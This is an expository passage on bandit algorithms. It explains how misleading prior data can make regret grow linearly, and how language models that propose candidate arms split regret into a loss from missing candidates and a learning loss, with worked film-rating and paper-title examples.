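The harm wrong data can do depends on how the algorithm uses them. In an experiment in *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026), two arms had means of 0.6 and 0.5, and the algorithm started with 500 samples of each arm from a related problem. It also received a limit on how far the means could differ between the two problems. When the old data and the limit together implied that the better arm's mean was at most 0.54, regret stayed logarithmic, because 0.54 is above 0.5. When they implied at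 most 0.45, the algorithm played the worse arm in almost every round, and regret grew linearly. Regret can also grow linearly if an operator tells the algorithm that a model's estimates are accurate to within 0.05 and they aren't.

One safeguard is to use observed rewards to set how much weight the initial data gets. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (2019) describes an algorithm that considers a list of possible weights, including zero, and repeatedly chooses the one that best fits the observed rewards. Its regret bound is no worse than with the bandit data alone, except for a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of weights. This part of the guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the initial data, but the bound is of order T^(2/3), which grows faster than UCB1's √T bound.

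### The model as a proposer of candidates

Some problems have too many arms for any algorithm to try them all. Harris and Slivkins asked a model once, before play began, for a short list of candidate arms. UCB1 then played only those arms for 1,000 rounds.

In one task the arms were 1,682 films, and the reward was one user's rating on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten candidates, the small open model Mistral-7B earned an average total reward of 735 over the 1,000 rounds and Qwen-2.5 earned 672, compared with 570 for ten random films. With 19 candidates, the models earned 675 and 678, compared with 600 for random films and 617 for one random film from each genre.

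Regret against the best of all the arms has two parts. Write M for the best mean among all arms and M_C for the best mean among the candidates. Then

R(T) = T × (M − M_C) + [T × M_C − expected reward].

Regret has two parts, the loss from missing candidates and the loss from learning which candidate is best. UCB1's guarantee bounds the second part whichever model produced the list, because choosing among the candidates is an ordinary bandit problem with K arms. The first part depends only on the list and grows linearly unless the list contains a best arm.

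Suppose the best film has a mean reward of 0.9 but is not among the ten candidates, the best of which has a mean of 0.8. Over a million rounds, the missing film adds 100,000 to the regret, while UCB1's worst-case bound limits the loss from learning which candidate is best to about 33,000. A better bandit algorithm could reduce only the learning loss. The regret estimated from the algorithm's own log would not include the 100,000, since the log contains no rewards from the missing film.

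Another task isolates the first part of the regret. GPT-4o suggested a title for a research paper after reading its abstract, and the reward was the suggestion's similarity to the real title, which would itself score 1. For papers on theoretical high-energy physics, a single suggestion scored 0.65 on average. With one candidate there is nothing to learn, so the whole regret of 350 over 1,000 rounds came from the real title's absence from the candidates. With five suggestions, the average reward was 0.73 and the total regret from both parts was 270. Five titles that a standard search method picked from other papers scored only 0.40.

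Adding candidates to a list can't make its best one worse, but it leaves fewer rounds for each. On open-ended questions, the models typically did best with three or four candidate answers. A run of 1,000 rounds is also too short for UCB1 to find the best candidate in a long list. With 19 candidates played about equally often, each has a bonus of about 0.5, which is larger than most differences between films. The film scores therefore mostly reflect the average quality of the list and don't show how good its best film was. Harris and Slivkins chose UCB1 partly to grade the entire list.

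The same split applies when the arms are language models. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) proves regret bounds for an algorithm that sends each prompt to one of several models. Regret is measured against the best model on the list for that prompt, so the bound doesn't account for a model outside the list that would have answered better.

An operator can make part of the loss from missing candidates independent of the model by adding random arms to the model's list. With 300 films drawn at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one is in the top 1%, even if all the model's suggestions are poor. When one is, UCB1's guarantee holds against a film of at least that quality. But the algorithm then has to estimate the value of 300 more arms, which takes far more than 1,000 rounds. For future work, Harris and Slivkins suggest a less demanding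 approach, in which the search gradually concentrates on the kinds of candidates that have done well. That could reduce the loss from missing candidates during a run, but the speed would again depend on the model's suggestions.
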